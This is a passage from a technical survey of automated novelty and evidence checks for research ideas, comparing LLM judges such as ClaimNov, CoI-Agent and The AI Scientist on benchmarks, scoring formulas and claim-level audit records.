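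They also compared the AI Scientist's loop and the Idea Novelty Checker, each run with two models, with a judge that was simply prompted and used little reasoning. The next table covers the 154 novel papers and 154 generated ideas. Its middle columns are calculated from the published scores for each class.

| Checker and model | Novel papers called novel | Generated ideas called novel | Macro-F1 | Cost |
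|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 54 | 77.2 | $82 |
| AI Scientist, GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 | 48.1 | $28 |
| Idea Novelty Checker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 89 | 64.2 | $31 |
| Idea Novelty Checker, GPT-5.4 | 142 | 117 | 52.6 | $31 |
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 | 1 | 85.4 | $3 |
| Simple prompt, GPT-5.4 | 88 | 3 | 76.6 | $5 |

This judge outscored the two dedicated checkers by 8 to 29 points across both sets of ideas. Four of the six researchers had also helped build the Idea Novelty Checker, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

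The checkers failed in different ways. The Idea Novelty Checker approved most of the generated ideas, as expected from its generous definition of novelty. The AI Scientist's loop approved too many ideas with Claude Opus 4.6, but with GPT-5.4 it rejected 131 of the 154 novel papers. The same loop can therefore be lenient or extremely strict depending on the model, so the default "novel" labels that Beel and colleagues saw in 2025 were not a fixed property of the loop.

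The comparison was not entirely fair to the dedicated checkers. The simple prompt included instructions to apply the standards of a leading conference and not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods, which closely matches how the researchers chose their labels. The Idea Novelty Checker counts new combinations as novel, so some of its "errors" reflect a different definition. The searches also excluded papers from March 2025 onward, to keep out early versions of the submitted papers, so they could not find any precedent from the six months before the September deadline.

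### How retrieved papers mislead a judge

Retrieval can make a judge too harsh or too lenient. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten ideas that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly in all three attempts without retrieval and incorrectly in all three with it. Half were novel papers and half generated ideas.

One of the novel papers combined two mathematical tools for measuring how far apart two distributions are. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 judged the parts known but the combination new, as the reviewers had. Given one paper on each tool, it matched each part of the idea to a paper and dismissed the whole as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, it rejected an idea because of a single paper with a similar theme, although that paper did not cover the contribution that reviewers valued.

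With generated ideas, the opposite happened. One was a system that would learn about taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first classed it as a broad combination of known components. After reading five papers, none of which covered the whole idea, it changed its verdict to novel. The model had relied on those papers instead of its existing knowledge of the field, and the prompt encouraged this by defining novelty relative to the papers provided.

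The researchers chose these cases because retrieval had made the verdict worse, so the cases don't show how often that happens. Across all 308 ideas, retrieval spoiled 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts, but the published scores imply that it also corrected about 25 wrong ones. With retrieval, GPT-5.4 approved 81 novel papers instead of 70, and eight generated ideas instead of none. The average effect is small because these changes mostly cancel out.

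### Good reasons and poor scores

A judge can name the right similarities and differences and still give the wrong score. *Is this Idea Novel?* tested this with RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still scored novelty separately. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed and converted their novelty scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into an idea and merged the reviewers' comments into one justification. The judges saw the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works for each idea and had to justify their scores.

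On the 277 test ideas, the best of seven models, GPT-5, reached a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. Picking scores at random, with each equally likely, would yield about 18.5. No model gave the right score to any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had considered not novel. The models' scores were off by about one point on average (0.93 at best), while answering 3 every time would have given a smaller average error of 0.86.

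Their justifications looked much better. GPT-5's covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. Under 1% of GPT-5's own points lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

This contrast may be exaggerated. GPT-5 made many points that the reviewers had not, and a long list is more likely to include the right ones. The researchers had also kept only ideas whose human justification a model could trace to the idea or the supplied abstracts, which made those justifications easier to reproduce. Still, the score depends on deciding how much each old or new part of a proposal matters, which is harder than listing the parts.

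*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. None exceeded a macro-F1 of 17.1, and most of the scores they gave were 3 or 4. The researchers argue that a model's internal state contains a more accurate assessment than the score it writes.

Their remedy has three stages. The model first reasons about the idea using verbal descriptions of the five levels, with no numbers. When it finishes, a small statistical classifier predicts the level from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers then insert the description of that level into the model's answer, and the model continues with a justification.

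Across nine open models, the method reached macro-F1 scores of 20.0 to 25.2. It beat the best alternative for each model by a relative average of 22.3%, or roughly four points on the 100-point scale. Most models also began to identify some ideas at both extremes. But the best result is still less than seven points above random guessing, and the method requires access to the model's hidden states.

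The classifier learned from ideas with human scores, so it may have learned how reviewers use the scale. The results therefore also don't establish that the models already contained a better assessment than the one they gave. When Schopf and colleagues applied the classifier to the first word of the reasoning, it averaged 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the last word. Much of the useful signal was therefore present before the model had reasoned about the idea.

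### Middling scores and a preference for generated ideas

It may seem odd that judges avoid high scores but sometimes prefer generated ideas to novel human ones. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose that a judge's score is

score = 3.5 + *k* × (true novelty − 3.5) + *b*

where *k* is the judge's sensitivity to real differences in novelty and *b* is a bonus for features that merely look novel, such as an unusual combination of methods. Consider a human idea with a true novelty of 5 and no bonus, and a generated idea with a true novelty of 2 and a bonus of 0.4.

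| Sensitivity | Human idea's score | Generated idea's score |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| *k* = 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.75 |

The less sensitive judge gives both ideas a middling score, so a small preference for the generated idea is enough to put it ahead. This preference would disappear on a five-point scale, where both scores would round to 4, but it decides the result of a paired comparison because the judge has to choose.

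The same model would explain why small changes in wording have such large effects. If most ideas receive nearly the same score, a prompt that slightly changes the bonus can reverse many comparisons. The warnings against trivial combinations may work by reducing the bonus for ideas that only combine known methods.

The preference also depends on the prompt. When GPT-5.4 judged ideas one at a time against a leading conference's standards, it approved none of the 154 generated ideas, but it also rejected 84 of the 154 novel papers. When asked which of two ideas was novel, with no further guidance, it chose the generated idea about half the time.

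This explanation is untested because RINoBench contains only human ideas and Sternlicht and colleagues did not ask for scores on a scale. A direct test would have the same judge score human and generated ideas one by one, then compare them in pairs.

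## Novelty checks that compare an idea claim by claim

Most good papers reuse some earlier work, so a check that gives one verdict on a whole idea can reject a proposal that is partly new, or pass one and treat all of it as new. If the check rejects an idea without an explanation, the reader also can't judge whether it relied on the right earlier paper.

Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov to avoid these problems. It compares each claim in a proposal with earlier claims, then decides whether any single paper already covers the idea. In their tests, it rejected nearly all disguised copies of published papers and very few ideas labeled as new. But it missed most of the looser duplicates that a generator produced without being told to copy.

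### Earlier checks on separate contributions

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim-level system for peer reviewers. It extracts one to three contributions from a finished paper, retrieves up to ten earlier papers for each, and compares the full texts. For each comparison, a language model decides whether the earlier paper can refute the claim of novelty, cannot refute it, or is an unclear case. To answer "can refute", the model must supply a passage from each paper. The software checks that both passages exist and changes the answer to "cannot refute" if it can't find them.

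This rule protects authors from invented evidence, but it also means that a failed quotation produces a result that looks favorable to the paper. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they consider a false accusation more harmful than a missed precedent. They warn that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting paper. They published reports on more than 500 conference submissions but left measuring the verdicts' accuracy to future work.

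NoveltyScope, the system by Tian and Liang, uses the same three answers and adds a score from 1 to 5. One model role argues for low novelty, another argues for high novelty, a third chooses the score, and a fourth can request one revision. On 50 papers, ten at each level, the best version was off by 1.16 points on average, barely better than the 1.20 from answering 3 every time. A careful comparison of claims can therefore still lead to an inaccurate score.

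### How ClaimNov works

ClaimNov first uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to list the contributions a proposal claims, usually two or three. The model labels each claim as a problem, a methodology, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result, and records its attribute and value. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the reference pool.

For each claim, ClaimNov retrieves the most similar earlier claims of the same type, with at most one from each paper. It takes ten from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one. In a validation test, the paper a reviewer had named appeared in the top ten 78% of the time when the search was limited to one type, compared with 52% when it covered all types.

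GPT-4o mini then rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the proposal's claim:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated |
| 2 | Same topic only |
| 3 | Partial coverage, with important details missing or different |
| 4 | Strong coverage, with minor details missing |
| 5 | Full coverage |

The software converts each level to a number *e* between 0 and 1:

*e* = (level − 1) / 4

It sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and combines them into the coverage of the claim, *a*(*c*):

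*a*(*c*) = (*e*₁ + α*e*₂ + α²*e*₃ + …) / (1 + α + α² + …)

Here *c* is the claim, *e*₁ is the value for its closest match, *e*₂ the value for the next closest, and so on. Both sums have one term for each retrieved claim. The discount α is 0.5, so each further match counts half as much as the one before it. The claim's novelty is 1 − *a*(*c*).

A weighted average then gives the novelty of the whole proposal, *N*(*P*):

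*N*(*P*) = 1 − Σ *w*(*c*) *m*(*c*) *a*(*c*) / Σ *w*(*c*) *m*(*c*)

*P* is the proposal, and Σ sums over its claims. The weight *w*(*c*) depends on the claim's type: 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a methodology and 0.1 for a resource. The importance *m*(*c*) is the same for every claim in a proposal, so it cancels out. It matters only when ClaimNov scores a full paper, where claims with more supporting passages count more. A score of 0 means earlier work fully covers every claim, and 1 means it covers none. The type weights reflect what Liu and colleagues consider important in AI research, and they say other fields may need different weights.

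In the last stage, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the abstracts of the matching papers and the claim profile, which lists each claim with its closest matches and their ratings. The prompt does not include *N*(*P*). The model decides whether a single paper already addresses the "same core problem AND same core approach". A proposal that merely builds on earlier work passes. If the model rejects the proposal, it names the paper and the claims that the paper covers.

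### The invented example, scored

Suppose that ClaimNov found three matches for each claim in the invented hypothesis about citations:

| Claim | Type | Levels of the matches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce invented citations in long documents | Problem | 3, 2, 2 | 0.39 |
| Train on progressively longer texts | Methodology | 5, 3, 2 | 0.75 |
| Halve the number of invented citations | Result | 2, 2, 1 | 0.21 |

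For the methodology claim, the levels 5, 3 and 2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the coverage is

(1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.75

The novelty of the proposal is then

1 − (0.4 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.21) / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 0.59

A score of 0.59 suggests a moderately new idea, but it doesn't show that an earlier paper fully anticipates the method. A proposal with three claims, each with a coverage of 0.41, would get the same score even if no paper fully covered any of them. The profile shows the difference by listing the level 5 match by title. If that paper had used the training to improve summaries, the verdict judge should pass the proposal, because the problem would be different. The authors could then credit the method and claim only its new use.

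Averaging also weakens the effect of a single precedent. If one of ten matches is at level 5 and the other nine are at level 1, the coverage is only about 0.50, even though one paper is enough to refute a novelty claim. This is a good reason to base the verdict on the profile instead of the score.

Liu and colleagues traced two cases that show how the profile works. One was a conference paper on designing molecules together with the steps for making them. A reviewer had attributed part of its method to an earlier paper. ClaimNov rated the earlier paper's coverage at level 3 and passed the proposal with a score of 0.71. The other was a disguised copy of a paper on reinforcement learning. Its score of 0.52 was not dramatically lower, but a single earlier paper covered three of its four claims at level 4. ClaimNov rejected the copy, then passed it once the researchers removed the original from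 the pool.

### Four sets of test proposals

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,060 proposals in four sets:

| Set | Proposals | How the researchers made it | What a good check should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers | 400 | Rewrote 100 recent conference papers as new proposals, in four increasingly heavy disguises | Reject if the original is in the pool, pass if it isn't |
| Later-realized ideas | 400 | Generated ideas from older papers and kept those with a contribution that appeared only in later papers | Pass |
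| Disputed papers | 160 | Rewrote papers after a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already made one of their contributions | Find the earlier paper without automatically rejecting the proposal |
| Hybrids | 100 | Added one contribution from an earlier paper to a later-realized idea | Pass, and name the earlier paper |

The heaviest disguise starts from a different problem, removes the method's name, and replaces specific numbers with general statements. The researchers discarded five originals because their pools contained no other papers, which left 380 disguises. Each remaining pool held the original and up to 19 related papers.

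The originals appeared after March 2026, and the judge's training data ended before then, so the judge could not have recognized them from training. The pools for the later-realized ideas were larger, with a median of 174 papers. "Later-realized" is a generous label, because an idea qualified if researchers published even one of its contributions.

### Seven existing checks

Liu and colleagues ran seven existing checks on the same proposals and pools, and added a simplified version of OpenNovelty. This version compares a proposal's contributions with abstracts found by keyword search and rejects the proposal only if earlier papers refute every contribution. Every check that needed a judge used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

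| Check | Disguises rejected, original in pool | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
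| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The filter by Si and colleagues rejected nearly everything. It would look perfect on the disguises alone, but it also rejected 359 of the same 380 proposals after the originals were removed. The filter compares each idea with the five closest papers and rejects it if any one of them is judged to have the same problem and approach. That allows five chances for a false match, but if the comparisons were independent, each would still need about a 47% chance of a false match to produce a 96% rejection rate. The individual comparisons must therefore find matches far too easily.

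AutoResearchClaw compares words without using a language model, and it caught only the lightest disguise. ScholarEval scores an idea against several earlier papers but has no built-in cutoff. It rejected nothing at the cutoff the researchers chose. At the best cutoff in hindsight, it caught 359 disguises but also rejected 29.5% of the ideas that were later realized. The researchers also chose the cutoff for ResearchAgent, so its poor result may not reflect how well it works in its own system.

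CoI-Agent came closest to ClaimNov, although it judges the whole idea at once. *Chain of Ideas* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system retrieves papers and asks a model whether any is so similar to the idea that the two "can be considered identical". If so, the system shows the generator its earlier failures as examples to avoid and generates a new idea. This strict standard probably explains why CoI-Agent raised few false alarms, and it suits a test in which the old ideas really are copies.

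The test can't establish that ClaimNov is better than CoI-Agent on whole ideas. The results are not independent, because each original paper had four disguised versions and many later-realized ideas shared a starting paper. For example, 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms came from a single starting paper. Once Liu and colleagues allowed for this dependence, the two checks did not differ significantly.

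In a small trial with pools of about 180 papers, ClaimNov cost a total of $0.087 per accepted idea, compared with $0.047 for CoI-Agent. ClaimNov's final verdict cost $0.010, less than the $0.039 for CoI-Agent's check, but that figure excludes the many claim comparisons that come before the verdict.

### Which stages matter

The researchers also changed one stage of ClaimNov at a time:

| Version | Disguises rejected, original in pool | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
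|---|---|---|---|
| Full ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 | 1.5% |
| Judge reads the eight nearest abstracts instead of the profile | 373 | 57 | 11.8% |
| Fixed rule based on the ratings, with no verdict judge | 349 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Reject if any paper covers the central claim | 380 | 197 | 56.8% |

The profile mainly prevents false alarms. Without the profile, the judge catches slightly more disguises but rejects about eight times as many ideas that were later realized. Adding the eight nearest abstracts to the profile raised false alarms from 6 to 25 of the 400 ideas, so the extra text made the judge stricter even when it had the ratings.

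The last version has the same weakness as the filter that rejects an idea after a single "yes". The OpenNovelty-style check has it too when it rejects a proposal because earlier work refutes any one contribution. That rule raised its false alarms from 11.5% to 55.8%. Comparing claims separately therefore helps only if the final decision allows a good proposal to contain old claims.

The fixed rule rejects a proposal if *N*(*P*) is below 0.5 or if one earlier claim covers any of its claims at level 4 or higher. It did nearly as well as the full system, but partly because the disguises match their originals so closely. The ratings barely separated claims that reviewers had called new from those they had called already known. The coverage score ranked a known claim as more covered than a new one only about 55% of the time, compared with 61% for embedding similarity and 50% for chance. Liu and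 colleagues conclude that the score can help order claims but offers no good cutoff between new and old.

### Proposals that are partly old

The hybrids test whether a check can accept a good proposal that contains an old part. ClaimNov passed 91 of the 100, CoI-Agent 76, The AI Scientist's first version 18, and the filter by Si and colleagues none. The added contribution caused most of the rejections, since ClaimNov had passed 99 of the ideas before it was added and CoI-Agent 98.

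ClaimNov also rejected only 3% of the disputed papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent and 53% for the first version of The AI Scientist. The conference had evidently considered these papers worth accepting despite one disputed contribution.

But ClaimNov ranked the right earlier paper first for only 25 of the 100 hybrids and 21% of the disputed papers. An ordinary keyword search over the whole proposal did so for 74 of the hybrids, and embedding similarity did so for 37% of the disputed papers.

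One reason is that ClaimNov ranks papers by how fully they cover a single claim, while a reviewer tends to name the paper closest to the whole work. Another is that the first stage misses claims. ClaimNov extracted a resource claim in only 12 of the 39 cases where the dispute concerned a resource, though it extracted a methodology claim in all 42 cases where the dispute concerned methodology.

The reviewers' disputes are also noisy evidence. People who examined 100 of them judged only 59 to be real disputes about novelty and found the correct earlier paper attached to 67, so no check could have named the right paper every time.

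A simple fix is to take the verdict from ClaimNov and the paper's name from the keyword search. This combination passed 67 of the hybrids with the right paper named, compared with 53 when the verdict came from CoI-Agent instead. The OpenNovelty-style check passed 64 on its own but raised more false alarms on the later-realized ideas.

Naming the earlier paper matters because a proposal that passes the novelty check may still need rewording to credit that paper. The generator may not do this on its own. When Du and colleagues gave generators the decisive earlier paper, only 61 of 175 proposals credited it correctly.

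### Changing the literature instead of the idea

Removing the original paper is a useful test because the proposal stays the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the pool or from chance. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) had already turned this principle into a broader test. Liu and Zhai are two of ClaimNov's four designers, but the benchmark does not include ClaimNov.

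The benchmark rests on three rules, or axioms. A paper's novelty score should fall when the pool covers more of its content, rise when the pool becomes less relevant, and fall when the pool moves later in time. For example, let *s*(*P*, *C*) be the score of paper *P* against pool *C*. Adding a copy of *P* to the pool should give

*s*(*P*, *C* with a copy of *P*) < *s*(*P*, *C*)

The test checks only whether the score changes in the right direction, so nobody has to decide how new the paper is. Liu and Zhai applied such tests to ten systems, using papers from ten areas of AI research. For four of the systems, the table gives the share of papers whose scores moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, and random scores would pass up to 50% of the time.

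| Change to the pool | Distance to the nearest paper | NovaScore | The AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrased copy | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Scatter a quarter of the paper's claims among other papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Switch to papers from a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Remove the papers it cites | 59% | 38% | 64% | 23% |
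| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

The first system measures the embedding distance to the most similar paper, and it beat the language models at finding copies. It did worse when the old claims were scattered across several papers, because no single paper resembled the whole. NovaScore breaks a text into small statements and looks for each one in the pool. Its average score fell as more of the claims appeared there, whether in one paper or several. But even checking claim by claim, it missed more than a quarter of exact copies.

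OpenNovelty gives no score, so Liu and Zhai tested whether it identified the right paper as the source of an overlap. On 100 papers from two areas, it found the source of every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrased copies, and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims. It wrongly flagged none of 99 unaltered cases. This is the best evidence that a language model can find scattered overlap, though here too the researchers had planted the overlap.

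Real precedents were harder to detect. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered NovaScore's rating in 47 cases and raised it in another 47. The nearest-paper measure moved in the right direction in 25% of cases. It didn't change in the rest, because the named paper was usually not the closest one in the pool.

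### Planted copies and real duplicates

ClaimNov's main result also depends on planted copies, which were easy to find. In a subset of 347 disguised copies, a keyword search ranked the original first essentially every time, even though the researchers had required nearly all the wording to change. Shared technical vocabulary is enough to identify the original in a pool of 20 papers.

Liu and colleagues therefore enlarged some pools to about 200 papers. ClaimNov then detected 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised proposals, down from 35 in the smaller pools. CoI-Agent detected 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight of the 40 proposals after the original was removed, compared with one for ClaimNov. Pools of either size are tiny compared with the real literature, and the researchers supplied the papers in them, so the test is weak evidence of whether either system would find the right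 paper in an open search.

The results on duplicates that arose naturally are more worrying. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the generated ideas and matched some to an earlier paper that it judged to have done the same thing. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of 407 such ideas, while the judge that read abstracts instead of the profile rejected 55%. The comparison favors the abstract-reading judge because Opus read the same abstracts when making the matches. People checked 15 of the matches and agreed with nine. A version of ClaimNov that retrieves ten matches for every claim rejected one of those nine. The abstract-reading judge rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that people considered new.

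A likely explanation is that a disguised paper keeps all of the original's claims, so the original matches nearly everything in the profile. When a generator arrives at a known idea independently, its version usually differs in some details, which lowers the ratings. A check strict enough to avoid false alarms on new ideas then misses these duplicates.

Not all of the later-realized ideas are new either. People examined 45 of them and confirmed only 28 as new relative to the pool, or about 60% of the full set after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 new ideas and none of the 17 old ones. Its false-alarm rate of 1.5% is therefore low partly because it rarely rejects anything but a close copy. The disguises with the original removed give a cleaner estimate of 4.7% (18 of 380).

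Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises and the generated ideas that it later judged, and a model may treat its own writing differently. With two judges from other companies, the profile again reduced false alarms, from 25 to 1 of the 400 ideas for gpt-oss-120b and from 104 to 26 for Llama 4 Maverick. But both judges also caught fewer disguises with the profile, and for gpt-oss-120b this loss slightly outweighed the gain from fewer false alarms. All the proposals concern AI research, so nobody knows how well the claim types and weights would work in biology or physics.

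### Why earlier papers helped here

Sternlicht and colleagues found that retrieval rarely helps a judge much, but they tested a different task from the one ClaimNov succeeded at. ClaimNov's judge had to decide whether a particular paper already contained the idea, and the researchers knew the answer because they had planted the paper. Sternlicht's judges had to predict whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference. Five related abstracts may not be enough to predict that, because an idea can be absent from the literature and still be an obvious combination of known methods.

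The same difference affects *Is this Idea Novel?*, in which judges received the related papers but still gave poor scores. They had to rate each idea on a five-point scale derived from reviewers' opinions, which requires weighing how much each difference from the related papers matters.

Reviewers' novelty scores are also hard to separate from their view of a paper's quality. In a test by Liu and Zhai, RAG-Novelty's scores correlated strongly with the reviewers' (0.69), although an exact copy usually didn't change its scores. Giving it the literature for a different paper barely changed the correlation (0.68), so a judge can agree with reviewers about novelty without using the earlier papers. The correlation disappeared when the test included only accepted papers.

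Experiments have found that loose abstracts can make a judge too harsh. Sternlicht and colleagues saw this with a new combination of known parts. The judge that read abstracts instead of ClaimNov's profile also raised more false alarms. ClaimNov reduces this error by requiring a single paper to cover both the core problem and the core approach.

That requirement would probably make ClaimNov less accurate on the data from Sternlicht and colleagues. Many of the generated ideas in that data were unoriginal because they combined familiar methods, and ClaimNov would pass such an idea if no single paper had made the same combination. Nobody has yet tested ClaimNov on those ideas.

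## Auditor records of what is unsupported

A laboratory that receives only a verdict on a proposal doesn't know which of the proposal's claims it can rely on. Some auditors therefore also keep a record of each claim, including those for which they found no evidence. ClaimNov's profile does this for novelty claims, but a proposal also makes claims about causes, methods and expected results.

### What an entry contains

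Systems use different formats, but a useful entry has six parts. It states the claim and names its facet so that a reader can find the sentence in the proposal. It quotes or locates the source passage, because a reader given only a link to the whole paper would have to search for the relevant line. It also gives a status, describes the search behind that status, and notes what the system or its user then did with the sentence.

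Three statuses are enough for most claims. A claim is "supported" if a passage backs it as worded, "contradicted" if a passage conflicts with it, and "unresolved" otherwise.

The table below is a record for the made-up hypothesis that training on progressively longer texts will halve the number of citations a model fabricates in long documents. Papers A and B are also made up. All the searches covered the same two databases on the same day.

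| Claim | Facet | Source passage | Status | Search terms | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models invent citations in long documents | Problem | Paper A, results: invented citations rise with document length | Supported | "fabricated references", "document length" | Keep the sentence and cite Paper A |
| They do so because they lose track of the text | Method | None found | Unresolved | "citation errors", "context length" | Call it an assumption and plan a test |
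| The number will fall by half | Expected result | None found | Unresolved | "length curriculum", "fabricated references" | Change "will halve" to "may reduce" |
| No one has trained a model this way | Novelty claim | Paper B, methods: the same training, used to improve summaries | Contradicted | "length curriculum" | Delete the claim and credit Paper B |
| No one has used this training to reduce invented citations | Novelty claim | None found | Unresolved | "length curriculum" with four terms for invented citations | Replace it with the databases, queries and date |

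"No one has tried this" takes up two rows, one for its broad reading and one for its narrow one. The proposal assumes the claim about losing track of the text but never states it, so a program that only split the proposal into sentences would miss the claim that most needs a test.

### Why "unresolved" needs its own status

Suppose an auditor checks ten claims and finds support for five, a contradiction for one, and nothing about the other four. If it counts the unresolved claims as supported, the proposal scores 90%. If it leaves them out, the score is 83%, and if it counts only the supported claims out of all ten, the score is 50%. Reporting the three counts separately would show that four claims still need work, which none of these percentages shows.

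Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, worked out a strict rule for missing evidence in a different domain. Their specification covers search engines that write answers from web pages. It asks whether an answer relies on a source without disclosing a relationship that matters, such as a product recommendation taken from a review by a paid affiliate. The auditor makes four judgments, each of which can be 1 (yes), 0 (no) or U (unresolved):

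- *I*: the source has a relationship with the subject of the question
- *A*: the answer adopts the source's claim
- *M*: the relationship affects how a reader should take the claim
- *D*: the answer discloses the relationship

The result is

*R* = U if any of the four is U; otherwise *R* = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*)

An *R* of 1 means the answer omits a relationship that matters. Of the 81 possible combinations of the four judgments, one gives 1, 15 give 0 and 65 give U. An auditor that finds no relationship therefore can't declare the source independent. The specification's label for such a source is "no observed relation", with a note that its independence is unverified.

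The rule is stricter than logic requires. If the answer never adopts the source's claim, there is no omission to report, whatever the other judgments are. A rule that stopped at that point would settle 66 of the 81 combinations, compared with 16 under the strict rule. Zhou and colleagues accept the lower number because they want every settled record to contain all four judgments. They tested only whether their software follows the rule, using synthetic records with no human labels. It did, but they point out that an incorrect judgment about what matters would pass these tests too.

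The best policy for novelty claims probably depends on whether the auditor finds a precedent. One precedent is enough to contradict "no one has tried this", even if half the planned searches are unfinished. If the auditor finds none, the claim stays unresolved, and the search log can support only a statement about what the search found.

### How the choice of sources changes a status

In biomedicine, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a checker called KnowHD that compares a hypothesis with stored knowledge. A language model first splits the hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into single claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves documents from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and looks up the relevant genes, chemicals and diseases in a knowledge graph, which is a network of relationships extracted from papers. A model then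 judges whether this material fully supports the claim. The hypothesis receives a score:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

In one test, GPT-4o-mini used the knowledge graph to write hypotheses about chemicals and genes. KnowHD found support for 50% of the claims when it checked only the graph, 51% when it checked only the papers, and 73% when it checked both. An entry has to describe its search because an auditor that checked only one source would have marked more than a fifth of the claims as unsupported when the other source had the evidence.

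KnowHD's score also counts a claim as zero whether the literature contradicts it or nobody has studied it. The difference is crucial for a new hypothesis, since a contradicted premise is a reason to stop, while an unstudied one may be the reason to run the experiment.

To test whether grounded hypotheses are more often true, Xiong and colleagues built TruthHypo, a set of 2,024 questions about how two biological entities are related. The answers come from papers published from 2024 on, while the retrieved material dates from before 2023. For each question, the models chose among three answers, for example a positive relationship, a negative one or none. Of the four models tested, all long since surpassed, GPT-4o was the most accurate, averaging 67% when it had both papers and the graph.

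GPT-4o-mini was right on 61% of the chemical and gene questions overall, and on 73% of those where its groundedness was above 80%. Groundedness is thus a useful signal, but more than a quarter of the well-grounded hypotheses were still wrong. When the model wrote five hypotheses per question with papers and the graph available, keeping the most grounded one raised average accuracy from 59.9% to 63.4%. With no retrieved material, a majority vote among the answers worked slightly better than choosing by groundedness (61.9% against 59.8%).

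For a third of its questions, TruthHypo treats "no relation" as the correct answer because the knowledge base contains no direct relationship between the two entities. Some of these pairs may be related in ways that nobody has reported yet, so a model could lose points for a correct hypothesis. An audit record is meant to prevent this problem.

The evidence for open-ended hypotheses is thinner. Xiong and colleagues took 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses with very different groundedness scores and asked two experts which one in each pair was more likely to be true. The experts chose the more grounded hypothesis 59% of the time, equivalent to 32 of the 54 pairs. The researchers report this as statistically significant, but if each pair counts once, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The tests also measured truth, not novelty. A system that always keeps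 the most grounded hypothesis may keep the most familiar one.

### Evidence for and against each method

ScholarEval (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is designed to examine an idea's soundness and contribution separately. It produces a written review that shows the evidence on both sides.

To check soundness, a language model lists the methods in the idea and searches for passages about each one. The system downloads the papers it finds, extracts their methods and results, and discards those that aren't relevant to the proposed use. It then writes up the support for each method, the contradictions and suggestions. In one example, a biologist wants to find the partners of a bacterial protein by using it as bait. The system reports that similar experiments have worked in other bacteria but that this kind of test often gives false positives, and it suggests ways to reduce them.

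For contribution, the model identifies where the idea claims to advance the field, such as in its data or evaluation. It searches abstracts, adds papers that the closest matches cite and others that Semantic Scholar recommends, and compares the idea with each paper in each of those areas.

Moussa and colleagues tested ScholarEval on 117 ideas from human-written papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. A language model extracted 1,076 separate points about these ideas from the papers' peer reviews, and subject experts corrected them. Another model then scored, from 1 to 5, how well each ScholarEval review covered each point.

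| Reviewer | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| ScholarEval, using Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.77 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 2.18 |

The gain over the same model working alone is substantial, but the average is still below the midpoint, so the reviews missed or only touched on many of the experts' points. The measure also has no penalty for wrong objections, so a reviewer could score higher by raising more objections. In a separate blind study, 18 experts submitted their own ideas and rated 46 reviews. They said they would use an average of 2.7 references from a ScholarEval review in their research, compared with 1.1 from a review by OpenAI's system.

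The format has no section for questions the search did not settle. Moussa and colleagues warn that the system may misjudge a method that the literature has not yet shown to work, and may overrate a contribution if it fails to retrieve the relevant papers. A method with nothing under "support" might be a bad choice or an untried one, and a reader needs the "unresolved" status to tell which.

### Records that a system keeps while it writes

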